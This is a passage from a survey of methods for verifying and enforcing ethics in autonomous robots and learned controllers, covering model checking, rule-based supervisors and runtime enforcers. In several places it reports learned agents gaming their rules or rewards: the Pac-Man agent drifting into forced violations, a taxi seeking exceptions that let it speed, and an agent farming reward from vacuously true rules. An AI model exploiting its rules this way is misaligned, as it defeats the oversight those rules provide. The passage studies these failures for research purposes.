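The group chose this limited language deliberately. Its 2022 paper describes a tension between expressing a mission in detail and proving things about it, and reports that the group gave up on Prolog for validation because some questions might be undecidable. As a result, the ontology has no operator for obligation, no probabilities and no way to weigh one rule against another, so whoever writes the mission must settle any conflict between rules beforehand. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that a richer method, based on the event calculus, can reason about competing ethical priorities, but they worry that commanders would find it harder to understand. Their choice is sensible for a method that relies on a commander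 understanding the orders, provided that the mission's author has foreseen the conflicts.

OWL has also caused some trouble because it does not treat missing information as false. If an author forgets to say where a mission starts, the reasoner infers that it starts with some unnamed goal instead of reporting an error. If an author enters two starting goals, the reasoner may infer that they are one goal with two names, unless somebody has stated that they are different.

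The same feature affects safety rules. The group wanted the reasoner to approve a vehicle for a mission only if the vehicle could recognise every constraint, but found the reverse easier to write in OWL: if a vehicle can perform a mission, it can recognise every constraint. If someone then simply enters that a submarine can perform the mission, the reasoner concludes that its sensors are adequate. In 2022 the group was exploring SHACL, a language for checking whether data has the required form, which could report a missing entry as an error.

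### What the group tested at sea and in simulation

Phoenix and Aries both operated in the open ocean, and Aries ran missions in Monterey Bay that branched on success or failure. Brutzman and colleagues state that neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its mission software. The sea trials are therefore good evidence that the three-level design can control a real submarine, but they did not test ethical constraints.

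To test that part, the group had people play through an eight-phase version of the sailor-overboard mission in both Prolog and Lisp. It also laid out all four missions in its simulator, the AUV Workbench, which models how a vehicle moves through water or air. The group did not report how often a simulated robot misidentified a boat or missed an imminent violation. In 2020 it still listed field experiments and automatic testing of every choice in every mission as future work. The 2022 paper lists "tested operational maturity" among the framework's advantages, which is a fair description of the vehicle control but overstates how well the ethical constraints have been tested.

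The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* page described the same four missions in mid-2026. The project's long-term aim, according to the school's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* repository, is to show that no technological limit prevents people from holding robots to the kind of ethical constraints that already apply to humans.

### When a phase wrongly reports success

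Exhaustive testing covers what the robot does after each report, but not whether the report is true. Searching an unmapped area, for instance, can involve too many combinations of obstacles to test them all. The group therefore sets a time limit. If the search takes too long, the tactical level reports failure, and the orders already specify what to do next. This works well when a skill fails in a way the robot can detect. But if the robot mistakes a fishing boat for a pirate boat and reports that it has identified the pirates, the strategic level follows the path for success.

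Small error rates add up across the phases of a mission. If the robot reports the outcome of each of five phases correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all five reports are correct in 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of missions. In about one mission in 20, the robot would at some point follow instructions that the commander had approved for a different situation.

These errors also limit the commander's responsibility. The group argues that a commander who has seen every path tested can reasonably accept legal accountability for mistakes in the orders. This is a stronger basis for accountability than the signature in Arkin's responsibility advisor, because the commander knows what the robot will do after each outcome. The group also proposes digital signatures and a shared record of every message, so that investigators could tell whether a robot attacked on its commander's orders or because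 an enemy had captured it. Neither measure would answer Sparrow's objection in the case of the fishing boat.

How much this matters depends on where the robot works. In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues considered the underwater setting an advantage, because few civilians are there and charts show most seabed structures. A submarine that follows an enemy vessel to the edge of a protected marine area can turn back or ask for instructions. The pirate and hospital ship missions, however, take place on the surface among merchant crews, patients and possibly fishermen, so a false report of success could kill someone.

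## Agents whose ethical choices are model-checked

In the naval method, an officer reads every path through a mission, so the mission has to be short. A computer can search far more paths if someone first writes down in logic what to look for. This is called model checking. A program explores every state a system can reach and reports whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the program returns the sequence of events that led to the failure. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues at the University of Liverpool, and later Manchester, apply model checking to agents that make ethical choices. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, write that very few projects in machine ethics back their claims with a formal proof.

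### Checking the decision-maker and not the whole robot

Dennis's group programs a robot's high-level decisions using beliefs, goals and plans. Beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Goals are what the program is meant to achieve. Plans are supplied by a programmer, and each has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In one plan for an unmanned aircraft, the trigger is a new goal of avoiding a collision, and the condition is a belief that the aircraft is in its avoidance phase. The steps are to request a route to the right, follow it and wait to see whether the danger passes.

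Model checking usually works on a simplified model of a system, which an engineer has to build and may get wrong. The Liverpool group checks the agent's program itself. Its agent languages run on Java, and a tool called Java PathFinder can explore every possible execution of a Java program. The group's extension of this tool, AJPF, can also check claims about what an agent believes and what it has tried to do. Checking the program is typically much slower than checking a model, but the result applies to the code that will run.

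No tool can run through every possible state of the wind, the ground and the other aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, therefore check only the choices that the agent makes given its beliefs. Let □ mean "at every future moment" (in Murakami's logic it meant "settled"), and let B mean "the agent believes". An engineer would ideally prove

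□¬bad (nothing bad ever happens)

but the group settles for

□B¬bad (the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening).

To check the second formula, the model checker tries every combination of perceptions that could reach the agent at each step, so it doesn't need simulated weather. Ten true-or-false perceptions give 1,024 combinations per step.

The group could have added a model of the outside world, but any guarantee would then have depended on assumptions in that model that the robot's users would never see. Control engineers also have their own methods for analysing how an aircraft responds to commands. The new component replaces the pilot, and a regulator will want to know whether it decides as a pilot would with the same information. In a talk on this work, Fisher said that the method verifies what the system tries to do and why, rather than what it does.

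### Ranking principles when every plan breaks one

Arkin's governor can always hold fire, but an aircraft running out of fuel has no such fallback, because it will come down somewhere. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, presented Ethan, a programming language for such situations. The researchers followed it with a journal article in 2016. They developed their test scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot.

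In normal flight, an Ethan agent uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air, and the researchers assume that these are ethical. The ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan left or its plan isn't working. The agent requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the principles it risks violating, and then picks the most ethical. For the prototype, the researchers wrote these plans and labels by hand.

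*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the 2016 article's definition of a principle: if φ is a principle, the agent considers it unethical to "allow or cause" ¬φ. A policy ranks the principles. The general policy treats harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. Each phase of flight has a more specific version, which gives more serious violations higher numbers.

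The agent compares two plans rank by rank, starting at the highest, and prefers the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where the counts differ. Here are the options when fuel is low and the agent has found no safe landing site.

| Plan | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
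| Land in a field with people in it | People (5), the low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the low-flying rule (2) |

At rank 5, only the field with people has a violation, so landing there is the worst of the three plans. The other two plans tie at rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

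Under the group's rule, the agent compares the ranks without adding them up, so no number of lesser violations can outweigh a worse one. Adding them would give 10 for the power lines, 7 for the people and 6 for the road. The agent would still choose the road, but if a lorry blocked it, an agent that used totals would land among the people to spare the power lines.

The rule is also very blunt, because the agent checks only whether a plan puts a principle at risk, not how likely or how bad the harm would be. A field with one walker at the far edge counts the same as a field with a school sports day. The agent would also choose a plan that is certain to cut off a town's electricity over one with a tiny chance of hitting somebody. That may be the right choice, but the agent would make it however small the chance was.

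### What the search through 54 states proved

The group ran its model checker on another scenario, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps approaching, so the agent requests alternatives from the planner.

| Plan | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The turn-right rule (2) |
| Make an emergency landing | The low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4) |
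| Return to base | Other aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left first. If the intruder matches that turn too, the agent returns to base. In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so the search covered every order in which the plans might succeed or fail. The group proved four properties, one for each principle. The first reads

□(B concern(φ₁) → B others_violate(φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, φ₄))

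Here φ₁ is the turn-right rule, and the other three principles cover low flying, objects on the ground and other aircraft. The formula means that whenever the chosen plan breaks the turn-right rule, every plan the agent has not yet tried breaks at least one of the four principles. The other three properties list fewer principles as the broken principle gets more serious. Each proof explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues left open how the method would scale to larger problems.

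The paper concludes that "the agent will always make the most ethical choices", but the four properties do not quite establish this. Suppose a faulty agent made an emergency landing when it should have returned to base. Both plans risk hitting another aircraft, so all four properties would still be true, even though the landing also endangers whatever is on the ground. The paper mentions that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the best plan, and a regulator should ask for a proof of that stronger claim.

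Dennis and Fisher describe a more direct check on the landing problem, with an empty field as a fourth option. The model checker tried every combination of available options, of which there are 15 if at least one must be available. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on a road only when no empty field is available. In this version, landing on the road breaks the same principle as landing in the field with power lines, so the ranking doesn't favor either.

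None of these proofs could detect a mistake in the ranking, and the 2013 paper contains one. In its first scenario, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or go straight on into an aircraft with people on board. Either turn may also damage the aircraft itself. The text ranks a collision with the other aircraft as the worst outcome, at 4, and damage to the agent's own aircraft as the mildest, at 1. The printed code reverses these numbers. Under the comparison rule in the text, an agent with the printed ranks would go straight on, because that plan violates only the principle ranked least serious. This is probably an error in the listing, since the group reports that its agent turned left. Model checking would have verified that either agent followed its policy.

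### A robot that simulates each move first

The aircraft agent relies on a planner to label each plan with its risks. A robot can also predict the risks itself. Winfield, Blum and Liu, in *Towards an ethical robot*, built a robot with a "consequence engine", a simpler forerunner of the humanoid that Nallur describes. The test was whether it would stop a person from walking into a hole. The engine works in three steps:

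1. It simulates every action open to the robot, including how the people nearby will probably move.
2. It scores the result for the robot and for each person. The suggested scores are 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
3. If every action leaves the person equally safe, it lets the robot choose among its safe actions and carry on towards its goal. Otherwise it allows only the actions that are least bad for the person.

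The robot normally avoids collisions, but it will drive into somebody's path if its simulation predicts that they will otherwise fall into the hole.

The researchers tested this with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for the people. These steered around obstacles, so the rescuer could divert them by getting in their way. With one person in danger, the rescuer succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the other 42% or so, both fell. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one of those failures, in which the robot dithered between the two and reached neither. Winfield calls the robot "minimally ethical" and doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical in any formal sense.

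### A true property and a person in the hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) had to rewrite the engine before they could prove properties of it in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*. The version on the real robots added up weighted scores for safety and for progress towards the goal. The new version keeps the actions that are best for the humans and then, among these, those that are best for the robot. Ordinary goal-seeking code then picks whichever remaining action ends closest to the target. The proofs therefore apply to the rewritten engine, not the one used in the trials.

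The physical world also had too many states to search, so the researchers replaced it with a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot and two people start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The paper gives no count of the resulting states.

The model checker confirmed that the robot always reaches its target. It could not confirm that nobody falls into the hole, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. The researchers therefore proved a weaker property for both people. If the robot believes that a person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

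They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. It found that the first person never falls in, while the second falls in with a probability of 0.71875. The property is still true for the second person because it applies only when the robot has a safe path. The robot often has no safe path because of its own first move. Before anyone is visibly in danger, it goes to the far corner, the closest it can safely get to its target, which puts the hole between it and the second person. The engine simulates only one action ahead, so it cannot predict that a harmless move now will make a rescue impossible later.

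The 72% figure is useful for showing how much a reader could miss by looking only at the proof. It doesn't estimate how a real robot would perform, because the trial robots did much worse with the first person and had to deal with different movements.

Finally, the researchers checked the engine without any grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which might lead to any mixture of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. The model checker covered all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. The engine selects an action that puts a person in the hole only if every other action does too. It selects one that puts the robot in the hole only if every other action either does the same or harms a person, even if only through a collision. The robot would therefore destroy itself to avoid bumping into somebody. Many owners would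 want to change this rule, but Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for minor harms to people.

### The least bad option on the list

Proofs like these all show that, in every state the search covers, the agent selects a plan only if no other plan on its list is better according to the plans' labels and the policy's ranking. The list, the labels and the ranking all come from outside the proof.

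The aircraft that chose the road could still hit a van if the planner used a picture from a minute ago and the van has since turned onto the road. The plan would still be labelled as putting no people at risk, and the agent would still pick the best-labelled plan. Or the road could be empty, but the planner's map might not include a disused airfield behind the next hill. The agent would then land on the road and bring down a power cable that it could have avoided. The proof remains true in both cases. It would remain true even if the planner offered only the field with people in it, because when there is only one plan, it is also the least bad plan available.

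A false belief can also prevent the ethical reasoning from starting. In the code for the brake-failure example, the agent concludes all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed. If the brake sensor breaks without sending a warning, the agent will request an ordinary take-off route and never ask for alternatives. Arkin's governor has the same weakness when nobody has marked a clinic on its map.

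Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, accept a similar limit for their program, which also compares actions rank by rank. They write that a formally correct decision may still be inappropriate if the software has misclassified the situation. Their program improves on the grid robot in how it handles ties. When two actions have identical violations at every rank, it reports that the ethical model cannot decide, so that a person can be asked or someone can add a principle. On the grid, code that measured only the distance to the target settled such ties, and its choice of the far corner usually prevented the second person's rescue.

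Missing options are easier to address. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2018 that researchers in Bristol wanted the ethical layer to request more options whenever the existing ones were not ethical enough. In a later robot, a planner suggests points where the robot could intercept a person heading for danger. Someone must still decide when an option is good enough to end the search, and an aircraft low on fuel cannot search for long. False beliefs are a perception problem, and the relevant evidence about them is a measured error rate.

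### The house that would not evacuate

Catching a wrong ranking or rule is a problem of validation. The usual approach is to ask the people affected to review and approve the rules. Dennis and Fisher doubt that this is enough because of their group's experience programming a smart home to follow the doctrine of double effect.

The house could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. The programmers gave having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and gave people being safe a value of 10. They expected the house to respond to a fire at night by turning on the lights and evacuating everyone. It didn't, and the reason takes a few steps to see:

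1. People can leave only if they can see, and at night they can see only if the lights are on.
2. The lights are therefore a means to getting people to safety.
3. The lights have a negative value, so they count as a bad effect.
4. The doctrine forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one.

The house would have let people burn to avoid the moral wrong of using electricity. Each entry in the model looks sensible, and a homeowner reading the list would probably have approved it. The researchers could not agree on a fix at first. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on, so that the bad effect would no longer be the means of escape.

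Dennis and Fisher use this example to distinguish two kinds of property. The first tests whether the program follows its ethical theory, and the house would have passed those tests. The second tests whether the theory gives the right answer in a situation where people already know it, such as "if there is a fire, evacuate, whatever the time of day". The second kind works as validation, but only for situations that somebody has thought to include.

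### When the context changes

A policy that suits one situation may be wrong in the next. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this using an earlier version of the same house. Each part of the ethical model has a condition attached, such as "it is night". In each cycle the agent checks which conditions are true, updates its values and then decides. For instance, being able to see has value for people who are awake in the evening, but none for people who are asleep.

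The researchers ran the house with two ethical theories. The utilitarian version turned on a games console to quieten noisy children whenever a parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version did so only for the presents, because the children would benefit from those, and otherwise it would have been using the children merely as a means. For both versions, the model checker went through every sequence of changing contexts and proved

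□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

where ◇ means "eventually" and D means that the agent has attempted the action. So whenever the house believes there is a fire, it will at some point try to evacuate. The formula sets no deadline, and a house that waited until morning would satisfy it. It also says nothing about whether anyone gets out.

Contexts can also overlap. Suppose the policy for landing ranks harm to people above damage to the aircraft, and the policy for flying over a nature reserve ranks harm to animals above damage to the aircraft. An aircraft landing in the reserve then has no ranking between harm to people and harm to animals. The 2013 paper on Ethan noted this problem and avoided it by assuming that an aircraft is only ever in one context. The 2021 system allows several at once, but requires that contexts which can occur together never assign different values to the same thing. Someone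 therefore has to find and settle the conflicts in advance, as with the Navy's mission orders.

### Obligations over time, and proofs that have to fit together

AJPF's formulas can mention beliefs and attempts but not duties. To check Ethan, the researchers had to store facts about ethics as extra beliefs inside the agent, which they disliked because beliefs added for a test might affect how the program runs. A logic with both deontic and temporal operators would avoid this. With f for "the robot has fired" and a for "the robot calls an ambulance", the formula

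□(f → O◇a)

means that whenever the robot has fired, it ought eventually to call an ambulance.

Drechsler and Plump describe two recent projects of this kind. Priya and Rao combined the two sorts of operator to specify fairness and explainability, and used theorem provers to check a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Ghosh and Smith labelled the actions in a model as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, used a model checker to analyse the resulting behaviour, and applied the method to an unmanned aircraft in a changing environment. These logics let engineers state richer rules, but people must still supply the labels.

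The wider problem is how to connect a proof about the agent's decisions to evidence about the rest of the system. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop in which Dennis and Fisher took part. They suggest specifying the conditions each component assumes and the results it guarantees. The aircraft agent would assume that any road labelled "empty" is empty, and the perception software would have to guarantee it. Engineers could then verify each component with the method that suits it best.

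This would at least put the agent's assumptions in writing, where a regulator could ask who is responsible for each one. But engineers do not yet have a good way to specify what counts as correct for a vision system, and any guarantee about one is likely to be probabilistic. Farrell and colleagues also list as open questions how to combine a proof about one component with test results for another, and how to be sure that both concern the same property. In one example they cite, in which a robot hands a table leg to a person, researchers used formal verification, simulation and physical experiments, and the results of each method helped correct the models and requirements used in the others. A change in the robot's surroundings, its task or the law can also invalidate an earlier result. For example, an aircraft with a proof for civilian airspace would need a new policy, new labels and a new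 proof before it flew over a battlefield.

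## Rule-based supervisors for learned controllers

The agents that Dennis's group model-checked choose among plans that a programmer wrote, so an inspector can read what they might do. A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no such plans. It tries actions, usually in simulation, gets a numerical reward or penalty after each one, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. In Q-learning, a common version, it learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. The finished controller consists of numerical weights, and an inspector won't find a rule about hospitals or patients among them.

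Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that machine ethics studies of learned controllers have increased only in the last few years. In a TU Wien dissertation, Neufeld describes two ways to make a learned controller follow written rules. Software can check the controller's options against the rules while the controller runs, or it can apply the rules during training so that the controller learns to comply.

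### A Pac-Man that may not eat ghosts

For the first approach, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, tested a "normative supervisor" on the arcade game Pac-Man. Pac-Man wins by eating all 97 food pellets in a maze where two ghosts wander at random. Touching a ghost normally ends the game, but after Pac-Man eats a "power pellet", the ghosts become scared and eating one earns 200 points. The researchers added a rule against eating ghosts, which conflicts with the reward for eating them.

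On each turn, the supervisor works as follows:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the moves available.
2. It turns these into facts, such as "Pac-Man is at (2,3)" and "a scared ghost is at (2,5)".
3. It adds rules about what counts as what. A ghost within one cell of the square to the north is in range to the north, and moving north then counts as eating it. This is cautious, because the ghost may wander off.
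4. A theorem prover combines these with the ban on eating ghosts and concludes that moving north is forbidden.
5. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves, and the controller picks the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

Arkin's governor vetoes an action after the controller proposes it. The rule-based supervisor acts before the controller chooses, so the controller can still take its best lawful option.

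The rules are in defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule's conclusion normally holds but an exception can cancel it. The rule on hospitals could look like this:

r₀: hospital ⇒ O¬fire

r₁: harmful act ∧ warning ignored ⇝ fire

The arrow ⇒ marks an ordinary defeasible rule, and ⇝ marks a "defeater", which can cancel another rule's conclusion but creates no duty of its own. If both conditions in r₁ are true, the ban in r₀ no longer applies and firing is permissible unless another rule, such as one on proportionality, forbids it. The 2009 governor could not store such a permission. A lawyer could add r₁ years later without changing r₀.

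### What happened in the games

The researchers trained a controller, which learned to hunt scared ghosts for points, and then ran it for 1,000 games under each set of rules.

| Rules | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| No eating ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| No eating blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| No eating ghosts or power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
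| No eating ghosts or entering the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The basic rule cut the number of ghosts eaten by about 97% and had almost no effect on how often Pac-Man won. The score fell mainly because the controller no longer collected points for ghosts. With rule sets that rarely exceeded 50 rules, the prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average and 97 milliseconds at most, whereas provers needed seconds for the hospital and trolley examples.

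*A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports an earlier, smaller test by the same team, in which the ghost-hunting controller ate no ghosts in 100 supervised games. In the later test, a better-trained controller ate about 43 in 1,000 games. A run of 100 games without a violation is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three violations per 100 games, which would be far too high for a weapon.

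### When every move breaks the rule

Pac-Man ate most of those 43 ghosts because it had no lawful move left. In that situation the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It takes each move in turn, supposes that the move is obligatory, reruns the prover and calculates

score = rules applied − rules defeated

The controller then chooses among the highest-scoring moves. This took up to 114 milliseconds, slightly too long for a controller that updates ten times a second. A more serious problem is that every rule counts the same. A ban on killing would count as much as a ban on blocking a doorway, and a programmer who split one rule into two would double its weight. The ranked principles in Dennis's aircraft agent avoid this problem.

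The supervisor can handle a duty that applies only when another rule is broken. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must be standing still when it does so. In a position where every move risked eating a ghost, the supervisor then returned only "stop". This rule has the same form as the order to fire the smallest missile, which produces a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

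Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man can run out of lawful moves only between two scared ghosts or in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. The proof assumes that each ghost blocks one direction. This holds in narrow corridors, but on open ground a ghost diagonally ahead would threaten two of the cells next to Pac-Man.

A filter that checks one move at a time can let the agent walk into such a position. Suppose cells 1 to 6 form a corridor with a dead end at cell 1, a side exit at cell 4, and food in cells 1 and 2. A scared ghost walks towards the dead end. The filter forbids any move that ends within one cell of the ghost's current position.

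| Turn | Pac-Man | Ghost | Moves that pass | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | West, stop, east | West, to eat |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | West, stop, east | West, to eat |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Stop, east | Stop |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Stop | Stop |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | None | |

Every move up to turn 4 was lawful. Pac-Man could have escaped only by heading for the exit on turn 1, but nothing in the filter's rules favored that move then, and the food lay in the other direction. The simulated robot on the five-by-five grid had the same weakness.

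To fix this, the researchers read the supervisor's violation reports and added rules that keep Pac-Man out of dangerous cells. This can work, but someone has to find the traps first, and the last two rows of the results table show how badly it can fail. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, yet it won only 13.9% of games when it had to avoid them. The bans created new dead ends. The controller also didn't account for its top-rated move being unavailable, so Pac-Man sometimes stood still until a ghost ate it.

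Exceptions caused a different problem. In one version, a Pac-Man that had eaten one ghost was allowed to eat more. It broke the rule 55 times in 1,000 games and ate 97 ghosts. According to the researchers, the controller earned more reward after each violation, learned from it, and got into more positions where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. The filter enforced its rules correctly throughout. A robot allowed to fire once someone fires at it might learn to drive where people shoot at it by the same process.

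### Putting the rules into the training

An agent that learns with the rules in force can discover that a corridor that looks rewarding leads to a penalty five turns later. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) moved the same supervisor into training, where the prover's conclusions determine when the agent is punished. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) found that this method handled only some kinds of rules and proposed counting violations to handle more.

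Rewarding compliance instead of penalising violations can fail badly. The rule "if pedestrians are at the crossing, stop" can be written p → s, which is true whenever p is false. An agent that earned a point each time the formula was true could idle in an empty street and collect points forever. Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan showed that in some scenarios the agent will either do this or ignore the rule, whatever rewards the designer picks. They therefore penalise the violation, p ∧ ¬s.

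AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes the researchers' later method, which ranks the rules and calculates how large each penalty has to be. In a grid world, the agent had to stay out of dangerous areas and also reach a market before a deadline, with the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once because it could not otherwise reach the market. It did not cross again, although a second crossing would have earned more resources. The researchers proved that an agent that learns optimal behaviour will break the rules as little as possible, giving priority to the highest-ranked ones. Outside small grids, however, it is hard to establish that an agent has learned optimal behaviour.

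Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the rules out of the reward altogether. Let π be a policy, which assigns an action to every state, and let R be the reward for the mission. The problem is to find the π that maximises

V(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)], subject to φ being true when the agent follows π

E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The constraint φ might require that, with probability at least 0.99, a home-care robot never enters an occupied bathroom uninvited. The algorithm improves the policy in steps and checks φ at each one. The proof guarantees only a local optimum, so the algorithm may settle on a policy that satisfies φ when another that also satisfies it would earn more reward.

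Their logic is based on Horty's logic for the gambler, but it compares choices by their average value. If the gambler has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 20, gambling is worth −5 on average and refraining is worth 5, so she ought to refrain. Horty's original logic could not reach that conclusion. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had already used the logic to check a finished policy's obligations and modify the policy to meet them. These methods require a model that gives the probability of each action's results, and the 2025 experiments used small sample models. Somebody must also defend the figure 0.99, which permits a breach in one run out of 100.

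Rules with exceptions also cause problems in training. In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) trains an agent under a set of advisors that represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Each advisor gives arguments for or against applying a rule in a given situation, and the agent learns from the resulting judgement. Writing the arguments by hand would be slow, so another algorithm extracts them from data. Alcaraz also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent exploits the rules. For instance, if a taxi may break the speed limit when it carries a sick passenger, it could learn to look for sick passengers whenever it is late. Alcaraz distinguishes cases where the agent itself brought about the exception and cases where it could have reached its goal while fully complying with the rules. These distinctions are also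 useful when considering Pac-Man's 97 ghosts.

An operator can change a filter's rules in seconds and see why it blocked a move, but the filter does not plan. A trained agent plans around the rules, but adding a rule may require retraining, and nobody can read what the agent has learned. The obvious solution is to train the agent with the rules and keep the filter as a backstop. The Pac-Man agent that stood still because its controller had never learned about the bans is a good reason to use both.

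### A care robot with "unless" clauses

Some of the newest systems do more than remove options. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built an enforcer that can order a robot to act. It handles what the field calls SLEEC rules, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural". The example is a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre with exercise and meals, under nine rules. One of them applies at mealtimes:

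- If the patient is not ready, remind them to eat,
- unless they are asleep, in which case wake them gently, and alert a nurse if this fails within five minutes,
- unless they are in REM sleep, in which case let them sleep and inform a nurse,
- unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), in which case alert a nurse.

The enforcer has three parts. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions such as "asleep". A rule engine determines which clause applies, and an executor translates the resulting duty into tasks that override the robot's earlier plans.

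To test the enforcer, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions, with the correct duty for each. The enforcer returned the correct duty every time. The robot received its duty an average of 76 milliseconds after conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after. The rule engine took under 2 milliseconds of that on average, and most of the rest went on handling data and passing it between programs. In 5,500 further tests on artificial rule sets, the engine's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but it stayed under 300 milliseconds for sets of up to about 300 clauses, which is ample for a care robot.

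The perfect score on the 750 tests shows that the program follows the rule, but not that the rule is right. In this notation, each "unless" clause applies only if all the earlier conditions are also true, so the last clause alerts a nurse about hypoglycaemia only if the patient is asleep *and* in REM sleep. If the patient is awake and at risk, the rule produces a reminder to eat. A nurse who read the English would probably expect an alert in both cases. The tests could not reveal this difference because their expected answers used the notation's reading of "unless". Four academic experts did review the rules, and the researchers say of a similar rule on exercise that the robot's main software should handle severe physical problems. The prototype on a real humanoid did not yet implement time limits, so the five-minute deadline existed only in the model.

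Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, drop "unless" because they consider it ambiguous. They rewrite rules that use it as chains of "if", "else if" and "else", in which the first true condition determines the result. In the enforcer's notation, which comes from another paper Inverardi co-wrote, a later true clause overrides an earlier one. Copying a list of conditions from one format to the other without rewriting them would therefore change the rule.

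### A robot arm with a learned conscience

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, replace most of the rules with a learned judgement. "Neuro-symbolic" means a combination of neural networks and explicit symbols. A small language model, DistilBERT, reads a description of the arm's next task and estimates the probability p that the task is unethical. The governor then calculates a risk:

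R = 0.6p + 0.2U + 0.2V

U, the model's uncertainty, is 1 minus the larger of the two probabilities p and 1 − p. V is the variance of those two probabilities. If R is below a threshold τ, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe pose.

The extra terms do not affect which tasks the governor can tell apart. With only two possible answers, U and V depend only on p, and R always rises with p. At p = 0.5, for instance, R is always 0.4. Any threshold on R is therefore equivalent to some threshold on p, and the only explicit rule left is the comparison with τ.

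The researchers trained the model on ETHICS, a collection of short texts that describe acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and held back a fifth of it for testing.

| | Model's answer: acceptable | Model's answer: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable in fact** | 1,173 | 324 |
| **Unacceptable in fact** | 419 | 866 |

The model was right 73% of the time. It passed 33% of the unacceptable cases and flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. Its loss on the held-back texts rose during training from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75, a sign that it was memorising examples. A model that answered "50%" to everything would score 0.69. By the end of training, the model was often confidently wrong, which is a problem because the governor acts on the model's confidence. The researchers acknowledge the overfitting but defend the governor as a conservative filter, which is hard to call it when it passes a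 third of the unacceptable cases. They ran the governor on descriptions of simulated arm tasks and call it real-time, but they give no figure for its delay.

### Robots that plan with a language model

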